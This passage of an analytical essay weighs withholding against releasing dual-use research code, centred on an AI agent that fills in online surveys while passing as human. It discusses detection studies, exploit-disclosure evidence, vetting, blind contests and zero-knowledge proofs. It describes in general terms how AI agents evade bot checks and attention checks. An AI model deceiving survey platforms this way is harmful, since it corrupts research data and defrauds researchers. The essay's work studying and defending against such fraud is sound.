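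The ban on further development needs an exception because it can conflict with replication. A researcher who wants to know whether a newer language model makes the agent harder to catch has to build the improved version.

The agreement's terms on publication need the most careful wording when the custodian is also the tool's author. Rothschild and colleagues wanted Westwood's code to test his claims, and an agreement that let him veto unwelcome results would defeat that purpose. The recipient should be free to report that the tool doesn't work. The author could reasonably ask for a few weeks to check a draft for restricted code, but no longer.

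### When tiered release is worth the trouble

Committees, templates and agreements take effort, so tiered release has to achieve enough to justify that effort. A simple model with invented numbers helps illustrate when it does.

- v is the yearly value of the code to research and defence.
- h is the yearly harm by people who could not have built it themselves.
- T is the number of years until an equivalent tool is public.
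- g is the share of v that remains when only vetted researchers have the code.
- λ is the chance that the code leaks.
- c is the cost of vetting.

The author publishes the findings in every case, so the model includes only what the code adds. Releasing the code in full yields T(v − h), withholding it yields 0, and tiered release yields T(gv − λh) − c.

Suppose v = 6, h = 10, g = 0.5, λ = 0.2 and c = 0.5, and an equivalent tool is two years away. Full release yields 2 × (6 − 10) = −8. Tiered release yields 2 × (3 − 2) − 0.5 = 1.5, which makes it the best choice. The table also gives the results for an equivalent three months away and for a much less harmful tool.

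| Yearly harm (h) | Years until an equivalent (T) | Full release | Withholding | Tiered release | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | −8 | 0 | 1.5 | Tiered release |
| 10 | 0.25 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 | Withholding |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 5.1 | Full release |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.2 | Full release |

With h = 10, shortening T to three months makes withholding the best choice, because vetted researchers don't have the code to themselves for long enough to justify vetting them. Full release is best for both values of T when h = 1, because restricting the code would lose half its value to prevent a small amount of harm.

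Tiered release does better than withholding when T(gv − λh) is greater than c, and better than full release when T[(1 − λ)h − (1 − g)v] is greater than c. With T = 2 and the other values unchanged, it is the best choice for any h between about 4.1 and 13.75. That range shrinks as T falls, and when an equivalent is less than about three and a half months away, tiered release is never the best choice, however harmful the tool is.

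The result also depends on the chance of a leak. In the two-year case with h = 10, withholding becomes better than tiered release once that chance exceeds 27.5%. This threshold is pessimistic because the model assumes that any leak happens on the first day and that leaked code brings honest users no extra benefit. The model also leaves out the option to change the decision later as more is learned, and that option favours both withholding and tiered release over full release.

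An author can't do much about T, but c is easier to change. Someone releasing a single tool has to recruit a committee and commission an agreement just for that tool, while a standing custodian could spread the work and expense over many projects. If that reduced c from 0.5 to 0.1, tiered release in the three-month case with h = 10 would yield 0.15 instead of −0.25, making it better than withholding.

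## Does withholding code slow misuse?

That comparison takes h and T as given, but an author seldom knows either. Here h counts only harm by people who could not have built the tool, so it depends on how many would-be abusers need the author's code. T is how long withholding the code delays them.

Withholding code achieves little if few of the people who would misuse it need the published version, or if an equivalent soon appears. Suppose 100 people would misuse a tool throughout the coming year if they had it, 30 of them need the published code, and an equivalent appears after two months. Withholding then prevents 30 × 2/12 = 5 person-years of misuse out of 100. If the equivalent took the whole year to appear, withholding would prevent 30 person-years.

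Researchers know most about whether withholding code slows misuse in the case of software exploits, because public catalogues record when exploit code appeared and when attackers used the flaw. The evidence on survey fraud is newer and less direct.

### What attackers do with published exploits

Some attackers use researchers' code. The security company Trustwave ran honeypots, decoy systems that record what attackers try, in six countries for six months. In February 2023 Fortinet patched a flaw in one of the products the decoys imitated, and researchers published exploit code the following week. Attacks on the decoys began six days later, and SC Media reports that every attacker Trustwave observed used a modified version of the published code. For a second flaw the gap was 17 days, according to Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC*.

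Three botnets, networks of hijacked computers, sent 95% of the exploit attempts. Published code can therefore lead to many attacks even if very few people use it. But the botnets' operators may not have needed the code. They were skilled enough to modify it, and some of them might have written their own a few weeks later.

People probably need less skill to misuse a complete tool than a demonstration. SecurityWeek reports that copycats of Mirai, a botnet that hit internet-connected devices in 2016, appeared after its source code became public. Mirai was a criminal tool rather than a research project, but it was production code.

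Most flaws that attackers exploit have no public exploit on record. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of real attacks and found a recorded public exploit for 36.4% of them. The share is much lower among flaws in general. An earlier study they cite found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 flaws, or about 4%.

Exploited flaws are roughly nine times as likely as other flaws to have public code, but this doesn't show that the code caused the attacks, because a flaw in widely used software attracts both researchers and criminals. For nearly two thirds of the exploited flaws, attackers apparently had no published code to use, unless it circulated somewhere the catalogues don't cover.

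It would help to know whether the code came before the attacks, but the attack dates are unreliable. Many record when a catalogue listed a flaw, which can be years after the first attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also found that one of their data collectors had been logging the publication of exploits as exploitation. This error produced 40% of the attack dates in their first measurement and made attacks appear to begin as soon as code was published.

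Estimates of how quickly code appears vary just as much. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, public exploit code that came after a flaw's disclosure appeared a median of 610 days later. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) gives a median of 12 days for serious flaws on the US government's list of those known to be exploited. Both figures may be right because the samples differ, but neither is a safe general rule.

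### Earlier attacks or more attacks

A few studies measure how publication affects attacks overall. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare flaws that researchers announced publicly with flaws they first reported privately. Public announcement made attacks start sooner and spread to more firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same.

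In a summary for LSE Business Review, the researchers add that attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. They think defenders installed countermeasures faster, so attackers moved on to something else. The study suggests that secrecy mostly changes when attacks happen, but it is more than a decade old and compares ways of disclosing a flaw, not the release of code itself.

Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding what to patch first, and the Cyentia Institute studied almost 500 organisations. According to a summary by CPS-VO, an online research community, they found that attackers were more likely to target a flaw once an exploit was public, but publication made little difference to whether organisations fixed it. This weakens the argument that publishing exploits pressures organisations into patching.

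Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* estimates that attackers gained a 47-day head start when exploit code came out before the patch. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports 98 days, also from Kenna's research. Kenna offers another explanation for the link between published code and attacks. Security companies can use the code to write detection signatures, so publication might make attacks easier to detect without making them more common.

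The most recent evidence comes from April 2026, when Anthropic gave a small group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws. The companies then disclosed many more flaws in their products. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares them with 26 large firms outside China that did not yet have the model.

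The number of the companies' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, but the number that attackers exploited within three months of disclosure stayed at about 6.5 a month. A standard forecasting system had rated the additional flaws about as likely to be attacked as earlier ones, so they did not seem to be worse targets. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable flaws available. If so, publishing another exploit may change which flaws they attack more than it changes how much they attack.

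Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks on the companies but not a moderate change in either direction, and the data cover only the first months. The results still fit Mitra and Ransbotham's finding that the total number of attacks barely changes.

Withholding an exploit probably delays misuse by days or weeks, mainly among people who copy code. That delay can help while users install a patch. But withholding also keeps the exploit from defenders, who could use it to detect attacks. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* describes a system that turns published exploits into rules for spotting attacks. For 33 of the flaws tested, usable exploit code was public a median of 22 days before anyone published the first such rule.

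None of this applies directly to a survey-answering agent. Nobody can patch surveys, so an agent that attackers get early may stay useful longer than an exploit does.

### The nonsense papers of SCIgen

SCIgen is a closer comparison, because it led to research fraud and there was no software flaw to repair. Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released it in 2005. The program assembles random computer-science papers, with graphs and references, from hand-written sentence patterns. The students wanted to embarrass conferences that would accept any paper, and one accepted a SCIgen paper that year.

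Other people used SCIgen to pad their publication lists. In 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew more than 120 papers it had generated. Cabanac and Labbé (2021), in *Prevalence of Nonsensical Algorithmically Generated Papers in the Scientific Literature*, searched for text typical of the program and found 243 papers from 19 publishers. Publishers had formally retracted 12 and silently removed 34. The other 197 were still online without a warning.

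Most of the people who submitted these papers probably needed the published code, because someone willing to submit gibberish under their own name is unlikely to spend weeks writing a grammar that generates it. Withholding SCIgen might therefore have prevented most of the 243 papers, but not necessarily the fraud, since people who wanted an undeserved publication could also have plagiarised a paper or paid for one.

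The damage was small but persistent. Cabanac and Labbé estimate that SCIgen produced about 75 of every million papers in information and computing sciences. That is a minimum, because their search could miss papers whose authors had rewritten the text. The search was possible because SCIgen's code was public and they knew which phrases to look for. A fraudster with a private generator would have been much harder to find.

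### How long GPT-2 stayed out of reach

SCIgen's developers never tried to withhold it, so it gives no estimate of how long withholding software delays misuse. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 does provide an estimate. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019, released only the smallest version at first, and withheld the largest until 5 November.

Other people had trained their own versions of the largest model before then. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained one, but he then decided not to release it. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had studied at Brown University, released theirs on 22 August, just over six months after OpenAI's restriction began. They had collected their own training text and adapted another team's code, and they estimated that the computing cost about $50,000.

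The obstacle to reproducing GPT-2 was money more than knowledge. OpenAI had described the model in a paper, which anyone who understood the field and could get the computing time was able to follow. That still excluded most people who might have wanted to generate spam, so for them the delay lasted until someone with more resources published a copy. Leahy decided not to publish his, but this made no lasting difference once Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs, an example of the unilateralist's curse.

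When OpenAI released the final version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, even though smaller versions had been public for months and the Brown version of the largest for 75 days. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't show whether the delay prevented any misuse. Perhaps few people wanted to misuse a model whose writing often became incoherent, or perhaps misuse went unnoticed because nobody could recognise the model's output.

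### Survey agents that anyone can install

The wait was even shorter for survey-answering agents. Rilla and colleagues tested nine agent configurations between 21 January and 11 February 2026, two to three months after Westwood's study appeared. They combined existing products for each configuration and wrote no agent of their own. Each configuration took the same survey 40 times without human help.

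Three of the nine agents were fully open: both the language model and the software that operates the browser were free to download. They ran on a single powerful desktop computer, with no fees beyond electricity. Two more used the same browser software with a commercial model, costing $0.04 and $0.60 per survey. The other four were complete commercial services, costing about $0.05 to $1.81 per survey. Human participants had received £0.75 for the same survey, so using the most expensive agent would have lost money, but several agents cost no more than Westwood's estimate for his own.

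Rilla and colleagues don't claim that fraud would be profitable at scale, and their prices leave out hardware and set-up time. Three further systems dropped out in the pilot. One couldn't get past an automated screen for bots, one failed during set-up, and one refused to take the survey on ethical grounds, however the team worded the request.

Each of the nine agent configurations failed at least one of the survey's detection checks, but no single check reliably caught them all. The agents' open-ended answers were the best way to detect them, and those from the fully open agents differed most from people's. The cheapest agents were the easiest for a reader of these answers to spot.

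The page-filling step that Westwood withheld was available from other sources within about two months, and some of the products were already on sale when his paper came out. For basic survey-taking, T is therefore close to zero. In the model from the last section, a T that small would make it hard to justify vetting anyone.

His scripts might still add human-like typing and mouse movements, but without completion rates or bot-detection scores, nobody outside his project can tell how much of an advantage they give.

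### Rebuilding a layer from its description

A fraudster could try to rebuild a withheld software layer from the paper that describes it. A detailed description is close to a specification, and AI coding agents have made it much easier to turn a specification into working software.

The best measurements come from exploit writing. Mosk reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, can take a short instruction and access to a program, find a flaw, and return a working exploit with little human guidance. This used to take skilled researchers weeks. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, the model scored 57.2, well ahead of GPT-5.5 (40.7) and Claude Opus 4.8 (38.1), which were then among the strongest public models. Those two still achieved about two fifths of the test's attack goals.

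Attackers may not even need a description. *PoCEvolve* (2026) presents a system that uses AI to generate demonstration exploits from the patches that repair flaws. The paper examined 26,803 flaws with public patches and found that in 97.1% of cases the patch was visible before the official disclosure, by a median of 18 days. If a researcher withholds an exploit for such a flaw, a model may still be able to work it out from the patch.

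Programming a computer to fill in a web page is much easier than programming it to exploit a new flaw. Companies automate form-filling every day to test their own websites, so an AI provider has no obvious reason to refuse to help with it. Panda and colleagues automated the task without Westwood's scripts.

None of these works measures how long a programmer would take to rebuild a withheld survey layer, so any estimate is rough. Someone who can already program could probably build a basic version in hours or days with a current coding agent. Making it look human would take longer, because the builder can't learn from a description which details a platform's detector picks up. They would have to find those details by trial and error, and might lose accounts in the process.

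Withholding code then mostly stops people who can't program and don't know how to direct a coding agent. That group is shrinking, and some of its members can already use ready-made agents. Some AI services refuse to help with misuse. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), browser agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity often disclosed that they were AI and declined surveys meant for people. But someone running an open model at home can choose one that doesn't refuse.

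### Counting agents in real surveys

Most studies suggest that online panels are not full of agents, which may be surprising if the tools are this easy to get.

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and used software to check their browsers for signs of automation. Zhang and colleagues gave respondents on seven platforms questions designed to distinguish people from AI. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked weekly ChatGPT users on Prolific to share their chat histories, then matched these against the studies the workers had completed.

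| Study | What it counts | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Respondents flagged as automated | 5,200 people on ten platforms | 11–16% on Mechanical Turk, 1% or less elsewhere |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who fail AI-detection tests | Seven platforms | 6–41%, against 2.4% of people tested in person |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions completed with ChatGPT's help | 712,930 submissions by 408 Prolific workers | 1%, with no rise in over three years |
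| Xu and Malkin | Agents, and open answers probably written with AI | 250 people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk | No agents; AI-written answers from under 10% to over 80% |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. Sehgal and colleagues counted people who took a survey themselves but consulted a chatbot, not agents that worked alone. Xu and Malkin recruited in July and August 2025, before browser agents were widely available, so we can infer little about 2026 from their result of zero.

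The first two studies are the hardest to reconcile. On Prolific, Gordon and colleagues flagged at most 1% of respondents, while 6% failed Zhang and colleagues' tests, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Part of the gap may come from people who are distracted or who paste questions into a chatbot, since they can fail a test based on answers without running any automation in the browser. In both studies, Mechanical Turk was by far the worst of the large platforms.

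Gordon and colleagues also noticed that the respondents they flagged gave poor, inconsistent answers. When they ran AI agents through the survey, the agents did better than people on nearly every measure. The flagged responses therefore looked like the work of crude scripts that have existed for decades, rather than an agent like Westwood's.

### Who did the counting

Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, paid for the study by Gordon and colleagues. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that two of the authors work for the company and a third used to advise it, while the others are academics who said they received no payment. Gordon and Rothschild also signed the reply that criticised Westwood for withholding his code.

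Prolific has a direct interest in the answer. Its chief executive, Bradley (2026), mentions in an open letter about the results, *The AI agent debate in online research*, that customers get back twice the cost of any response in which an agent is detected. Another survey firm, Verasight (2026), cites the same study as proof that its own respondents are human. Sehgal and colleagues, who declare no competing interests, also report a low result for Prolific, which makes the finding harder to dismiss as advertising, although they measured a different behaviour.

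Westwood declined an invitation to work on the Prolific study. He told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify its claims because Prolific hasn't given outside researchers its detection software. He has a point, although his critics make a similar complaint about his own scripts.

Even an honest count would leave out agents that escape detection. Suppose that a detector catches a share s of agents and wrongly flags a share f of people. If the true share of agents is π, the share that it flags is

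r = sπ + f(1 − π), so π = (r − f) / (s − f).

With r at 1% and no false alarms, the true share depends on s. It is 1% if the detector catches every agent, 2% if it catches half and 10% if it catches one in ten.

In its trial, Prolific's software caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and cleared all 124 completed by people. The true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, by the usual 95% standard, but that would hardly change the estimate. The larger doubt is whether the software would catch agents outside the trial, which used four commercial chatbots and one agent that Prolific had built. The trial did not include Westwood's agent or any agent that a criminal had designed to get past the software. Zhang and colleagues likewise validated their tests against only three known agents.

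The surveys give a fairly good count of crude scripts and unmodified commercial agents, but hardly any information about the well-disguised agents that withholding code is supposed to prevent.

### Why agents might be rare without any secrecy

Even if the low figures are right and agents are rare outside Mechanical Turk, Westwood's decision to withhold his scripts is an unlikely explanation. Ready-made agents were on sale throughout the period, and fraudsters were evidently not using those in large numbers either, so something other than a lack of code must have been holding them back.

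The need for survey accounts may be one obstacle to misuse. Rothschild and colleagues distinguish an agent that completes a survey when somebody gives it a link from one that operates inside a managed panel. The second kind has to join the panel, build up a believable history and avoid patterns that reveal that several accounts have the same owner. Leib Litman, co-founder of CloudResearch, which sells access to survey participants, told the Association for Psychological Science that Westwood's test was like robbing a piggy bank instead of a bank vault. CloudResearch requires a government identity document and a matching selfie.

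Litman's own research shows a way round this. He found people on Facebook buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker accounts, and a worldwide trade in which people, many of them in India, posed as Americans to take surveys. Such groups already have accounts and a motive but may well lack the skill to build a good agent, so they would be the most likely to gain from a finished tool.

Money may be another reason, since a cheat has little reason to buy a better tool when simple methods already pay. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 with a recorded decision where the instructions had clearly forbidden AI. Chatbots have been open to everybody since late 2022 and take no programming to use, yet AI assistance stayed at around 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of it. Most people on Prolific evidently don't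 cheat much, even when it is easy and nobody punishes them.

This gives an author reasons both to publish code and to withhold it. If tools aren't what limits fraud, publishing the scripts would probably have done less harm than Westwood feared. But because a few heavy cheats cause so much of the problem, one more capable group could quickly make it worse, and no one could predict that from a low average.

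A better test would compare the same platforms before and after the release of a complete agent. Panda and colleagues have released one, and Gordon and colleagues' survey from earlier in 2026 could serve as a baseline. If a repeat survey in 2027 found no rise in misuse, the case for withholding such tools would be weaker. A rise would be harder to interpret, because commercial agents are improving at the same time. To attribute it to the release, researchers would have to find traces of the released code in the responses, much as Cabanac and Labbé recognised SCIgen's output by its phrases.

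## Can others check the results without the full code?

A repeat survey might show how common agents have become, but it wouldn't show whether Westwood's agent does what he reports. Somebody has to test the agent itself or a faithful copy to find that out, and his critics say that withholding the code prevents this.

### What the critics cannot check

Rothschild and colleagues submitted their reply to PNAS on 27 February 2026. The journal rejected it on 22 May, and they posted it unchanged.

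Anyone can retest the attention-check results with the public part of the code, so their complaint about the code is too broad if it covers those results. The complaint does apply to the claims that the agent can complete a live survey page and pass for a person at the keyboard.

Most of the letter is about whether an agent could avoid being removed from a managed panel. Publishing the scripts wouldn't settle this, since Westwood reports no result on this question to reproduce. Somebody would have to run a new experiment, probably with the cooperation of a company like Prolific.

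Rothschild and colleagues also criticise a follow-up by Westwood and Samuel Frederick, which reports evidence of AI contamination in real survey data. They say it leaves out the questionnaire, sampling protocol and analysis. If they are right, this is the stronger complaint, because most of that material would be useless to a fraudster.

Outside criticism has already changed one claim in this debate. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had suggested, based on patterns in response times, that bots might have entered one of their Prolific datasets. Chetverikov argued that these patterns couldn't establish that. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the group accepts his argument but maintains that the danger is real.

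### Prolific's test and its invitation

Gordon, a co-author of the letter, works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise it. In his Research Live article, Gordon gives Westwood "an open invitation" to run the agent against Prolific's checks. Westwood could accept without publishing his scripts.

*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes the test behind the invitation. Gordon's team built a Qualtrics survey that looked like an ordinary psychology study and hid seven detection methods in it. They recruited 125 people through Prolific and had five AI agents take the survey 25 times each. Four of the agents were commercial products, and Prolific's engineers built the fifth to avoid detection.

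| Detection method | Share of agent runs it caught | Share of people it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 100% |
| Qualtrics' reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 93% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 96% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 71% |
| Questions people shouldn't be able to answer | 47% | 69% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 86% |
| Consistency checks | 30% | 85% |

The attention-check result supports Westwood, since these questions failed to detect about two thirds of the agent runs. It also provides a rough human comparison, which his study lacks. People passed 86% of the time, so an agent that passes 99.8% might look suspiciously attentive, although the two studies used different questions.

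Gordon considers the fifth agent the most similar to Westwood's. But he reports that it was the only one of the five to fail the attention checks at a significant rate, whereas Westwood's almost never failed them. The two agents evidently differ, so catching the fifth agent is weak evidence that Prolific would catch Westwood's.

The 125 agent runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they came from only five designs. Even if those five were a random sample of all the agents a fraudster might use, catching every one would still be compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with up to 45% of designs escaping. If 45% escaped, the chance of drawing five that didn't would be 0.55⁵, or about 5%. Gordon's team also chose people with the highest approval ratings, so the check might flag a larger share of ordinary participants.

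Westwood's refusal to work on Gordon's later study is the closest thing to an answer. One reason he gave Retraction Watch was Prolific's financial stake in the outcome. That reason also applies to the invitation, because the company would be evaluating its own product.

A fair test could hurt either Prolific, which sells the detection software, or Westwood, whose prize-winning paper says that agents can evade detection. The two also have similar reasons for secrecy. CloudResearch, Prolific's competitor, says that describing its detection methods "would be a gift to the people building the bots". A neutral tester could run the agent against the software and publish only the score, so neither side would have to show the other anything.

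### Asking the author

For now, a reader who wants the scripts has to ask Westwood. Anyone who gets them can do everything that public code would allow, and everyone else has to rely on what those recipients report. No figures exist on how he handles requests, but several studies have tested similar promises about data.

*Data sharing statements* (2025) describes emails to 419 authors of clinical research who had written that their data were available on request. Only 137 replied. Of these, 43 (about 10% of everyone contacted) were able or willing to share, 49 agreed to share if the requester met certain conditions, and 26 refused. The most common reason for refusing was an ethical or legal restriction.

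Authors' reply rates to requests vary a good deal. *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours* (2023) found that 54% of authors in PNAS and the *Nature* family of journals answered a generic request from a Gmail address. Two earlier studies it cites found that authors ignored 49% and 86% of requests.

*A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* reports that about 52% of requests to authors of brain-imaging studies received an answer, but only 29% produced something useful. Authors were less likely to respond to people they didn't know, or to messages sent to the contact address printed in their paper.

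An author's friends are more likely to get the code than strangers or critics, who often have the best reason to test a disputed claim. This is a serious weakness for checking results, so a few successful requests from colleagues would not be very reassuring.

These studies are about data, and researchers may treat code differently. Clinical researchers, for instance, may refuse requests to protect patients' privacy. But someone who writes a fraud tool also has a legitimate reason to refuse, and outsiders can't easily tell when it is an excuse. Publishing the number of requests and their outcomes would help, as the committee for the *WELD* dataset promises to do.

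### AlphaFold 3 and its web server

A journal can also accept substitutes for code. In May 2024, *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind to. Instead of the code, readers got pseudocode (a step-by-step description of the algorithms) and a free web server for non-commercial use.

Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues protested in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* that neither the server nor the pseudocode was enough to check the paper. The server allowed ten predictions a day. It didn't accept new molecules of the kind drug researchers work with, so nobody outside the company could test one of the paper's main claims. They said that turning the pseudocode into a working program of similar quality would take months. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly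 asked for the code without getting it.

*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal's policy allows exceptions, that editors consider many factors, including biosecurity, and that pseudocode can support reproducibility in such cases. She didn't say biosecurity was the deciding factor in this case. Wankowicz and colleagues thought a company was protecting a commercial product while gaining the prestige of a scientific publication.

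More than 500 people had signed the letter when AlphaFold 3's developers promised to release the model for academic use within six months. The total passed 1,000 by 28 May, according to ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, which argued that the promise, made in a post on X, was not binding. The developers kept the promise, and Goddard (2024) announced the release on 11 November in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*. The code was public for non-commercial use, but researchers had to submit a form and wait two or three days for approval to get the model's weights.

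AlphaFold 3 eventually had a tiered release, which let researchers test much more than the server had. Through the server, they could check only what it let them try. A hosted survey agent would have the same problem if it answered questions on a mock page but couldn't open a real one, because the dispute is about real pages.

Dunbrack's experience is harder to excuse, because *Nature* could have required the company to show him the code in confidence without releasing it to the public.

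### A reviewer who runs the code

Reviewers rarely run an author's code even when they have it. In France, an agency called cascad runs code for a fee or under agreements with journals, including for studies that use confidential data. Its reviewer runs the code on the data, compares the output with the paper's tables and figures, and issues a certificate. Readers then know that someone outside the project got the same results, even when they can't see the data.

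A certificate of this kind covers reproduction only. It also depends on the reviewer's competence and independence, so the author shouldn't choose the reviewer.

A reviewer would have no completion rate to reproduce for the part that Westwood withholds, so they would have to measure one by running the full agent on their own surveys.

This wouldn't take many runs. If the agent completed 100 surveys out of 100, the reviewer could conclude with 95% confidence that its true completion rate on surveys like those was at least 97%. With 300 out of 300, the rate would be at least 99%. The reviewer should choose the surveys, because an author could pick ones that the agent handles well. For each run, the reviewer should record the bot-detection score and whether the page accepted the answers.

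The result would apply only to the version and surveys tested. If a platform changed its detection a month later, the certificate would be out of date.

### Blind trials

CloudResearch's contest, *The Bot Olympics*, could test an agent against commercial detection without publishing the agent's code. It offers $50,000 to anyone who builds an agent that gets past the company's detection systems, with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as judges.

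For each agent, the judges mix 500 runs with 500 surveys completed by verified people. They label every response with an identifier that doesn't reveal whether it came from an agent or a person. The detection software classifies the responses, and the judges compare its answers with a key that only they hold. According to Paris's (2026) slides, also titled *The Bot Olympics*, the judges count both the share of agents caught and the share of people wrongly flagged, so a detector can't win by flagging everybody.

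This improves on Prolific's test because outsiders build the agents, the company doesn't know which responses came from the agents, and MIT publishes the results even if they embarrass the sponsor. Five hundred runs also give a fairly precise score, with a margin of error of about four percentage points at most.

CloudResearch planned to hold a round every three months. In summer 2026 it described the first as under way, with MIT's results due within weeks, but neither its announcement nor the July slides include any scores. It does report that its software caught every commercially available agent in its own tests without flagging any people, but that claim has the same weakness as Prolific's.

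The rules are also unclear about which systems an agent has to beat. The announcement names only CloudResearch's systems, but the slides let any company enter a detector and require the winning agent to stay above a detection threshold against every detector entered. The second task could be much harder, and the slides don't define the threshold.

CloudResearch argues that an unclaimed prize would be strong evidence that undetectable survey agents don't exist yet. It compares the contest to the $1 million that the magician James Randi offered for proof of paranormal powers, which nobody ever won. But a psychic who won Randi's money would have become famous, while a fraudster who expects to earn more than the $50,000 prize from an undetectable agent has good reason not to enter, because the slides say that if someone wins, "We learn exactly how — and fix it".

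If nobody claims the prize, that would therefore mostly be evidence about agents built by people who enter contests. A successful claim would be much more informative, because one agent is enough to show that getting through is possible.

The contest looks like a good way for Westwood to answer his critics, since he wants to warn people rather than make money from surveys. He would have to trust the MIT team with the agent, but not the public or a survey company. A good score would support his claim that the agent can pass for human on a survey page. It wouldn't show that the agent could join a panel and keep an account for months, because the contest's published design doesn't appear to test that.

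### Proving a result without revealing the method

All these checks require trusting someone with the code. In March 2026, Google's quantum computing group tried to avoid this by publishing a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it.

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) found a more efficient way for a quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much of the internet. Nobody has built a quantum computer large and reliable enough for the attack, but their paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, warns that such a computer could be smaller than experts had thought. They withheld the quantum circuits, the sequences of operations that the computer would carry out, because replacing the cryptography will be slow and difficult.

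They also worried that an estimate published without evidence could itself do damage, because cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence. Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote in the blog post *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that the proof let people verify the result "without providing a roadmap for bad actors".

The proof works roughly like this:

1. The group publishes a cryptographic hash of the secret circuit. This is a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the circuit, so the group can't swap in a different one later.
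2. A public program uses the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test inputs. The group therefore can't simply pick easy ones.
3. The program simulates the circuit on every input, checks the answers, and counts the qubits (the quantum version of bits) and the operations it uses.
4. Other software produces a short proof that the program finished successfully on a circuit with that fingerprint. Anyone can check this proof without seeing the circuit.

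If the circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. An honest outside tester would need far fewer tests. But someone working in private could keep making tiny changes to a bad circuit until it passed by luck, so each attempt must have an extremely small chance of passing.

The proof covers one step of the attack, the addition of two points on an elliptic curve. One of the group's two circuits does this with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the operations that account for most of the running time. The full attack repeats the step 28 times, with a small extra cost each time:

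28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2¹⁶) ≈ 81 million Toffoli gates

That fits the group's published limit of 90 million. The proof does not cover their most alarming estimate, that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a key in minutes. That estimate depends on assumptions about hardware, which readers have to judge as they would in any other paper.

### A forged proof

About two and a half weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof for a circuit that appeared to beat Google's on every measure. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company had exploited mistakes in Google's test program to make it miscount, and had made no advance in quantum computing. Google's original verification software accepted the forged proof, which listed the circuit as needing zero Toffoli gates.

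Google corrected the program, and Trail of Bits says the scientific claims are unaffected. But in the weeks before the correction, a valid proof was weaker evidence than it seemed. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs still require trust, but in programmers and cryptographers rather than experts in the subject. The company found the mistakes only because Google, while keeping the circuit secret, had published the test program and good instructions for using it.

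The same method would have limited use for a survey agent. It works for claims that a program can test by itself, such as whether a circuit adds two points correctly. Whether an agent passes for human on Qualtrics depends on another company's servers and on detection software that its owners keep secret, and the proof couldn't include either.

The fingerprint would be useful on its own, though, and takes almost no effort to produce. An author who withholds code could print its hash in the paper. If the code were tested a year later, by a reviewer or in a contest, readers could use the hash to confirm that it was the original version and not one the author had improved after criticism. Westwood could still publish a hash, but it would only rule out changes made after that.

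### Rebuilding the secret

On 1 June 2026, two months after Google withheld its circuits, Schrottenloher (2026) published circuits of almost the same size in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. They use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He released the full code and tested the circuits on 10,000 random inputs.

Gidney, a co-author of the Google paper, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) says that he and his colleagues never expected the secret to last the year. They had already published the key technique in a paper on a different quantum algorithm, and Schrottenloher made the connection.

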